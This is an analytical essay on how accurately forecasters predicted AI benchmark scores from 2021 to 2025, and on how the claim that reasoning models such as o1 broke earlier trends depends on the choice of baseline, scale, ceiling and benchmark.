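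Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group released MATH, opened a forecasting contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Entrants predicted the best scores on four tests as of 30 June in each of the next four years.

When the forecasts were made, the record on MATH was 6.9%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and over 50% by 2025. Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected so much by 2025. Google's Minerva then scored 50.3% in June 2022, three years early. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the best model scored 68%. The forecasters had thought scores this high were very unlikely on both tests. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video test, but slower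 on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

Google published Minerva's score on the day of the deadline. If Google had published it a day later, the best published score at the deadline would have been below 10%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. When scores rise in jumps, the size of a forecaster's error can depend as much on the deadline as on the forecaster's judgement.

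Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could give, which might explain some of their overconfidence. But other forecasters also missed the jump. Eli Lifland, who had a strong forecasting record, published a prediction in which he considered 50.3% even less likely. Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a prediction with no limit on its range. Minerva's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

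Some forecasts for the next year were more accurate. Steinhardt made his own in July 2022, and his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scores them. The MATH record rose to 69.6% by June 2023, a little below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was a little above his median for that benchmark. Forecasters on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%, and *Language models surprised us* reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

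### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 for 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events of many kinds. The next table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what then happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

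| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, another language test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI gold at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The MATH question about 2024 probably does not measure surprise at o1, because the score that settled it was probably lower than o1's 94.8% and may have come from a model that did not reason at length. The experts' median forecast was 80%, and they gave only a 5% chance to scores above 95%. They gave the actual outcome a 21.4% chance, which fits poorly with a score as close to 95% as o1's. Even if o1 had settled the question, the experts' median would have been 15 points too low, compared with the 38-point error on Minerva.

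The IMO result is better evidence that reasoning models surprised forecasters, because the systems that reached gold-medal level in July 2025 reasoned at length. But Google's specialised systems had already solved four of the six problems in July 2024, before o1-preview came out, so the forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% looked low even then.

Christiano and Yudkowsky, who disagree about whether AI progress will be continuous, had made their own forecasts in early 2022. Christiano gave an AI gold medal by 2025 a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records their bet, which covered the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Both men considered a gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky thought it about twice as likely as Christiano did. Someone who had found their views equally plausible should therefore make only a modest shift after the result, to about two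 to one in Yudkowsky's favour.

The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were at least 30 times the actual amount. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend, although many of those questions concerned quantities that change slowly.

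### The AI 2025 survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted the best AI scores at the end of 2025. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Respondents came mainly through posts on X and an AI newsletter, and they expected fast progress, with half expecting machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

The results in the next table come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. Cybench has 40 tasks from cybersecurity competitions. The last column shows the share of respondents' 80% ranges that contained the result, which would be 80% if they had judged their uncertainty perfectly.

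| Test | Best score before o3 | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the last figure in that row may be out of date.

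The overall FrontierMath forecast nearly matched the result because two opposite errors offset each other. OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey, after 138 of the 413 ranked respondents had answered, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The median forecast before the announcement was roughly 11%, about 30 points below the eventual result. OpenAI's announced score for o3, about 25%, already exceeded that median with a year still to go. Respondents who answered afterwards had a median about 10 points too high.

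The test itself may explain some of that later overestimate. Respondents saw a score from OpenAI's own testing, but the result came from Epoch AI's less generous tests. Faulty problems may also have held scores down. If the highest possible score was as low as 57%, a score of 40.7% would mean that 71% of the sound problems were solved.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified fell 7 points short of the forecast. Some respondents had argued that its tasks especially suit reasoning models, and others that scores tend to rise quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down, but OpenAI's later audit implies that a model could honestly score at most about 84%, so a forecast of 88% looks unattainable.

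The largest underestimate was for Cybench. Some respondents thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores, since these might suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. The organisers had also told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1.

Even successful forecasters sometimes overestimated progress. Three members of the AI Futures Project finished in the top tenth, but each did worst, relative to other respondents, on a test where progress was slower than they had predicted. That test was SWE-bench Verified for one of them and RE-Bench for the other two.

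### Hard programming problems in late 2025

Experts could still be too cautious a year after o1. The Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from a panel between 20 November and 20 December 2025 for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

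The benchmark's problems change over time, so the same model might score lower on a later set. A reader also pointed out that this set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The experts probably did underestimate progress, but a difference of three problems is too small to show by how much.

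### Errors before and after September 2024

The table compares forecasts made nine to 13 months ahead. A positive error means that the result was higher than the median forecast.

| Test and date of result | Forecasters | Error in points | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before reasoning models** | | | |
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind | +38 | +1.9 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind | +11 | +0.5 |
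| MMLU, June 2023 | Hypermind | +14 | +0.9 |
| **After reasoning models** | | | |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey, before o3 | +30 | +1.7 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey, after o3 | −10 | −0.4 |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | Whole survey | +20 | +1.0 |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | Whole survey | +13 | +0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Whole survey | −7 | −0.5 |

On either scale, forecasts for 2022, before reasoning models existed, were at least as wrong as forecasts for 2025. Surprise at reasoning models is therefore weak evidence that they broke the trend.

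The survey's respondents expected fast progress and already knew about o1, so their errors may understate how surprised Hypermind's forecasters would have been. Restricting the comparison to respondents who had not yet seen o3 partly addresses this, and their error on FrontierMath was still slightly smaller than the error on MATH in 2022.

The other weakness is that Minerva's jump may itself have been a break in the trend. If so, surprise is a better sign of a break than the argument implies. But it would also mean that AI had already made jumps of this size before 2024, which would make reasoning models less exceptional.

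Forecasters also adjusted their predictions after both jumps. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd took Minerva into account, and their forecasts were close to the MATH result a year later. Survey respondents who had seen o3 raised their FrontierMath forecasts by about 40 points, which was too much.

### A statistical forecast for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published a forecast calculated from a formula, which removes much of the human judgement. They fitted the formula almost entirely to models from before the change in training, so the forecast is close to an estimate of m, the score that the old trend would have produced.

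Their method has two steps. The first fits a straight line to the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one:

R = ct + d,

where R is the rating and t the release date. The second step converts the rating into a test score with an S-shaped curve,

score = σ(eR + f),

where e and f are constants fitted to all the available models. The rating has no maximum, so it can keep rising in a straight line while the predicted score levels off near 100%.

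Pimpale and colleagues checked the method by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones on six other benchmarks. Its typical error was 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. Some of these predictions were for only two months ahead, so they give little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

The next table compares the predictions for January 2026 with the results at the end of 2025.

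| Test | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best scaffold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the best result was 6 points below the forecast. The prediction for simple scaffolds was much too low, as far as different scaffolds can be compared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.7% with Anthropic's simple scaffold the month the forecast came out. The forecast assumed that a 33-point gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds would remain, but better models had made elaborate scaffolds less necessary.

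Progress on the other two tests was faster than forecast. Pimpale and colleagues expected RE-Bench scores to reach 1 around December 2026. The scores reached it about a year earlier, still within the 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low, which fits these two results. But they noted that developers had put little effort into raising scores on Cybench, and that METR had put little into RE-Bench. Some of the later gain could therefore have come from more effort with the same models.

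## How the verdict changes with baseline, scale and ceiling

Pimpale and colleagues fixed their formula before the results came in, but most claims about how far reasoning models broke the trend rest on choices that people made after seeing the scores. o1 was anywhere from 1.4 years behind the earlier trend to 22 years ahead of it, depending on the benchmark, baseline and scale. The baseline usually matters more than the scale, and the largest leads appear where earlier scores had barely improved.

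### A flat year in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI gives GPT-4, from March 2023, an ECI score of 126.2. The next model to beat it was Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, with 126.5. Before rounding, the record rose by 0.32 points in 0.96 years, or 0.33 points a year. Later in 2024, o1-mini scored 136.6 and o1 scored 142.7, a step of 6.0 points in just over three months. At the flat year's rate, that step was ahead of the trend by

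D = 6.03 / 0.33 − 0.26 = 18 years.

Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models rises 6.4 points a year. At that rate, the lead is 6.03 / 6.4 − 0.26, or 0.7 years. The table adds other baselines. Two of them come from an older edition of the index, published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Gopher was a DeepMind language model from December 2021.

| Baseline | Edition | Points per year | Years ahead |
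|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus | September 2026 | 0.33 | 18 |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus | Older | 0.80 | 7 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version, to Claude 3 Opus | September 2026 | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Line through non-reasoning models, 2023–2025 | September 2026 | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Gopher to GPT-4 | Older | 17.2 | 0.1 |

The figure is 7 years in the older edition rather than 18 because GPT-4's score there is 0.4 points lower. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that score is much wider than 0.4 points. In the newer edition it runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and the interval for Claude 3 Opus runs from 122.1 to 128.9. If the two errors were independent, the change in the record could have been anywhere from a fall of about 5.5 points to a rise of about 6.2. That rise would be 6.5 points a year, so the data are too imprecise to show that the year was flat.

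The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 121.9, more than 4 points below the March version, which shows how rough these scores are. The June version never held the record, so it doesn't belong in a frontier series, but starting the baseline with it gives the same rate as the long-run line.

o1 looks ordinary when measured from the Gopher baseline, but that baseline is no more reliable. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* advises caution with scores from before 2023, and the interval around Gopher's score is 27 points wide.

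The flat-year rate is also no use for measuring the effect of reasoning models. It puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet about ten years ahead of the trend, but that model did not reason at length and was released in June 2024, before reasoning models existed.

### The same gains under different choices

The next table collects the leads from the earlier benchmarks. "On trend" means less than half a year from the trend in either direction, "ahead" means a lead of half a year to two years, and "far ahead" means a lead of more than two years. These limits are arbitrary but the same for every row.

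| Benchmark and model | Baseline period | Scale | Years ahead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, o1 | March 2023–June 2024 | Percentage points | 0.9 | Ahead |
| GPQA Diamond, o1 | March 2023–June 2024 | Logit, corrected for guessing | 0.7 | Ahead |
| GPQA Diamond, o1 | March 2023–May 2024 | Percentage points | 2.4 | Far ahead |
| GPQA Diamond, o1 | March 2023–May 2024 | Logit, corrected for guessing | 1.8 | Ahead |
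| SWE-bench Verified, o1 | March–June 2024 | Percentage points | −0.1 | On trend |
| SWE-bench Verified, o3 as announced | March–June 2024 | Percentage points | 0.5 | Ahead |
| SWE-bench Verified, o3 as announced | March–June 2024 | Logit | 0.3 | On trend |
| FrontierMath, o3 as released | March 2023–June 2024, scores assumed | Percentage points | 4 to undefined | No usable rate |
| MATH, o1 | March 2021–March 2023 | Percentage points | 0.3 | On trend |
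| MATH, o1 | March 2021–March 2023 | Logit | 0.6 | Ahead |
| MATH, o1 | March 2021–May 2024 | Percentage points | 0.5 to 1.7 | Ahead |
| MATH, o1 | March 2021–May 2024 | Logit | 1.1 to 2.3 | Ahead or far ahead |
| AIME 2024, o1 | March 2021–May 2024, first score assumed | Percentage points | 22 | Far ahead |
| AIME 2024, o1 | March 2021–May 2024, first score assumed | Logit | 2.5 to 3.2 | Far ahead |
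| Codeforces, o1 | March 2023–May 2024, general models | Rating | 2.1 | Far ahead |
| Codeforces, o1 | February 2022–December 2023, specialised systems | Rating | −1.4 to −0.4 | Behind or on trend |
| ARC-AGI-1, o3 as announced | 2020–May 2024, GPT models | Percentage points | 65 | Far ahead |
| ARC-AGI-1, o3 as announced | 2020–early 2024, contest records | Percentage points | About 9 | Far ahead |
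| ARC-AGI-1, o3 as announced | 2020–late 2024, contest records | Percentage points | About 4 | Far ahead |
| ECI, o1 | March 2023–February 2025 | Index points | 1.3 | Ahead |
| ECI, o1 | March 2023–June 2024 | Index points | 5.6 | Far ahead |
| Time horizon, o1 | 2019–2025 | Logarithm of time | 0.1 | On trend |
| Time horizon, o3, expanded tasks | 2019–2025 | Logarithm of time | 1.3 | Ahead |

Every lead of more than five years comes from a baseline in which the record rose by less than four points a year.

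On GPQA Diamond, ending the baseline one month earlier, with GPT-4o instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adds 1.5 years to o1's lead over the trend when scores are measured in percentage points. Switching to logits changes the lead by 0.2 years with one baseline and 0.6 years with the other. The choice of baseline therefore matters more than the choice of scale, except on AIME, because its early scores were close to zero.

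Counting the verdicts would be misleading, because many rows share the same models and some rely on guesses. ARC-AGI-1 is the only benchmark where real scores put a reasoning model far ahead on every baseline, and that model was a preview that OpenAI never released.

### How much room the ceiling leaves

A test's ceiling limits how far ahead of the earlier trend a model can appear. If y₁ is the last earlier score, r the earlier rate of improvement and C the ceiling, a model that scores C is ahead of the trend by (C − y₁)/r minus the time since that last score. The next table applies this formula to o1's announcement, or to o3's for SWE-bench Verified, with scores in percentage points.

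| Benchmark | Last earlier model | Ceiling | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | GPT-4 | 100% | 0.6 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.6% | 0.9 years |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.5% | 2.1 years |
| AIME 2024 | GPT-4o | 100% | 31 years |

These limits help explain why o1's measured lead is so small on MATH and so large on AIME.

The logit scale removes this limit but magnifies small differences near the top. A rise from 95% to 98% is as large in logits as a rise from 50% to 72%. On a 100-question test, the first rise is only three more correct answers, compared with 22 for the second, so a few errors in the answer key can change the result near the top.

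### Which curve fits the records

Extending a trend also requires choosing a shape for it. Krakauer compared three shapes on five benchmarks: a straight line, a logistic curve, and a Gompertz curve, which is also S-shaped but levels off more gradually than it rises. He chose between them by AIC, where a lower value is better.

| Benchmark | Records | Best curve | AIC, best curve | AIC, straight line |
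|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | Logistic | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| GSM8k | 10 | Straight line | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| MATH | 9 | Straight line | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval, a programming test | 10 | Gompertz | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | Logistic | 16.7 | 29.6 |

The differences on MMLU and HumanEval are too small to mean much, and the HumanEval curve levels off at an impossible 104%. Only GPQA Diamond seems to give strong evidence for an S-curve, but AIC is too lenient towards flexible curves when there are so few points. The usual correction adds

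2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1),

where n is the number of points and k the number of fitted quantities, including the size of the scatter. With eight points, it adds 30 for the logistic curve and 6 for the line, which raises their values to 46.7 and 35.6. The line then has the lower value on all five benchmarks. This correction is severe when n is barely larger than k, so it is no proof that progress was straight. It does mean that seven to ten records can't support a curve with four adjustable parameters. Krakauer himself calls his conclusions provisional because of the small sample.

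Another way to choose a scale is to test how well each one predicts hidden scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores from 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest, combining seven transformations of the scores with twelve prediction methods.

Logits tied for best with probits, which replace the logistic curve with the cumulative curve of a normal distribution. Both had a typical error of 4.62 percentage points. None of the 15 most accurate combinations used raw percentages or plain logarithms. This gives only modest support for preferring logits to percentage points, because the test involved filling gaps in a table of known models, not forecasting future records.

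A transformation that keeps only the order of the models on each benchmark had an error almost as low, at 4.66 points. The scores are therefore good evidence of which model is better, but much weaker evidence of how much better it is. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* reports a similar result for the ECI, whose scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple ranking. A verdict about the rate of progress depends on the spacing between models, which the data determine less well than their order.

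The choice of measure can change the verdict even within one study. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the judgement of AI systems in experimental research with that of human experts, using two measures, a compute multiplier and a performance multiplier. It tried every possible break date with at least three models on each side, fitted separate lines before and after, and kept the date that improved the fit most. That date was 11 December 2025 for both measures. The break was clear in the compute multiplier. In the performance multiplier, chance alone would produce a break that large about 12% of the time, so the study kept a single trend for that measure.

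### Steady ability on an S-shaped test

Scores on most benchmarks rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, which can look like a break in the trend even when ability grows at a constant rate. Suppose a model's ability rises by one logit a year, and its score is the logistic function of its ability. The last column shows the score minus the value predicted by a straight line through the scores for years 0 and 3.

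| Year | Ability | Score | Gain in points | Apparent lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | – | – |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 | – |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 | – |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 | – |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 3.5 |

An observer in year 5 would see a model 3.5 years ahead of the trend, with a lead that had doubled in a year, which looks like a change in slope. By year 8, the same observer would see what looked like a collapse in progress, though nothing unusual had happened to ability in either case.

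A small improvement helps a model only on questions close to its level. When a model scores 2%, nearly all the questions are far too hard, so a slightly better model still fails them. At 50%, many questions are close to the model's level, so a small improvement turns many failures into successes. For a score p between 0 and 1, a small gain in ability raises the score by p(1 − p) times that gain. That factor is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.0475 at 5%.

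On the logit scale, the apparent lead is zero in every year, but only because the example used a logistic curve to produce the scores. If the true curve were a cumulative normal curve, and steadily rising ability took the score from 2.3% to 50% in four years, the yearly gains in logits would be 1.12, 0.97, 0.86 and 0.81, so steady progress would look like a slowdown. Using the wrong S-curve therefore distorts the rate much less than using percentage points, but it still distorts it, and nobody knows the true curve.

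### Which tests and which models count

The fast middle of the S-curve matters more because of how developers choose tests. Deveci and Ataman found that developers tend to report a benchmark less often, or drop it, once their models score high on it. New and harder tests then replace it. Of the 25 benchmarks in their survey on which no model had reached 80%, 15 came out in 2025 and eight in 2024.

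If scores on a test rise from about 2% to about 90%, they will grow slowly at first and then quickly, regardless of when the test was introduced. Tests introduced at about the same time will therefore speed up together, which can look like independent confirmation that progress accelerated. SWE-bench came out in October 2023 with a best score of 2%, so its scores were likely to accelerate somewhat in 2024 even if ability had been growing steadily.

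The mix of subjects also changed after 2023, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google adopted many more tests of mathematics, programming and tool use, but no new ones of reading comprehension or common sense. The essay on the y-axis argues that this change could have produced the ECI's acceleration in 2024. It reports that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The ECI corrects for this only if scores on every benchmark follow the same basic curve.

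The essay makes a similar argument about METR's time horizons. METR combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and the share of tasks solved began rising faster at about 25%, where the short tasks run out. If the longer tasks also separate models more sharply, the two measures may share a flaw, and their agreement about 2024 would be weaker evidence than it seems. WeirdML, a single test that separates models less sharply, showed no acceleration, which fits the argument. The essay describes its evidence as far from conclusive.

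Sharper tests would also exaggerate the gains of non-reasoning models tested on them, so comparing o1 with the progress of those models in the same year should cancel part of the distortion. By that comparison, o1 was about eight months ahead on the ECI, rather than the 1.3 years measured from the full line. The comparison does not correct for tests that particularly suit reasoning models.

A single index is also less meaningful if skills have started to improve separately. Krakauer found that one general factor explained 92% of the variation between models on four tests in 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after September 2024. The later figure comes from only four models, and saturation alone can weaken the correlations. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, one factor explained 90% of the variation among the 42 models with scores on the same four tests. This larger sample is stronger evidence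 for combining tests than Krakauer's four models are against it.

The choice of models can change the result as much as the choice of tests. OpenAI's main releases, the relevant series for measuring the company's own progress, improved by 2.2 ECI points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Measured against that trend, o1 was 5.6 years ahead. The relevant series for progress in the field includes all record-setting models without long reasoning, up to Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024. That series rose by 5.1 points a year, which makes o1 only 1.4 years ahead. It rose faster because other companies raised the record while OpenAI's main releases improved little.

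One weakness of record series is that a company that releases many small upgrades adds more points to the graph. Epoch AI therefore repeated its comparison of curves using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its broad conclusions stayed the same.

### Checks for a claim of a break

A claim that a model was years ahead of its trend requires at least two earlier measured scores, far enough apart that noise does not determine the estimated rate of progress. FrontierMath and AIME 2024 do not meet this requirement, and neither does the flat year in the ECI, when the rise was much smaller than the error in either score.

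The earlier scores should also come from the same questions, because some tests change their questions over time, and a single model's accuracy changes with them. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) found that on LiveCodeBench, the error in predicting a model's score for the next month more than doubled when the earlier score was 12 months old instead of one month old.

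The lead should then hold under a second baseline and a second scale. On GPQA Diamond, o1 is ahead in all four versions in the table, but its lead ranges from 0.7 to 2.4 years. On Codeforces, its lead disappears with the other baseline, so any claim of a break there has to be limited to general-purpose models. The ceiling must also be at least roughly known, and the scores should be well below it. SWE-bench Verified meets these conditions for o1 but not for the models of late 2025.

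A line that describes a real change in the rate of progress should pass the hardest check, which is to predict scores that were not used to fit it. Ho and colleagues ran such a test on their capability scores with data that ended in October 2024. They called this cutoff "maximally pessimistic" because they had deliberately chosen the point when reasoning models arrived.

Later ECI scores allow a similar test of the faster rate. A line through o1-mini and GPT-5 rises by 14.8 points a year. Extended to June 2026, it predicts 162.4 for Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. Continuing from GPT-5 at the non-reasoning rate of 6.4 points a year gives 155.4, well below Claude Fable 5's 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. A match within 0.1 points is partly luck, and Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so the later scores are not fully independent of the earlier ones. Still, this is good evidence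 that the index kept rising at the faster rate well after the first reasoning models.

The same test shows how little anyone could have known in December 2024. A line through o1-mini and o1 rises by 23 points a year and gives a prediction of 157 for GPT-5, seven points above its actual score.
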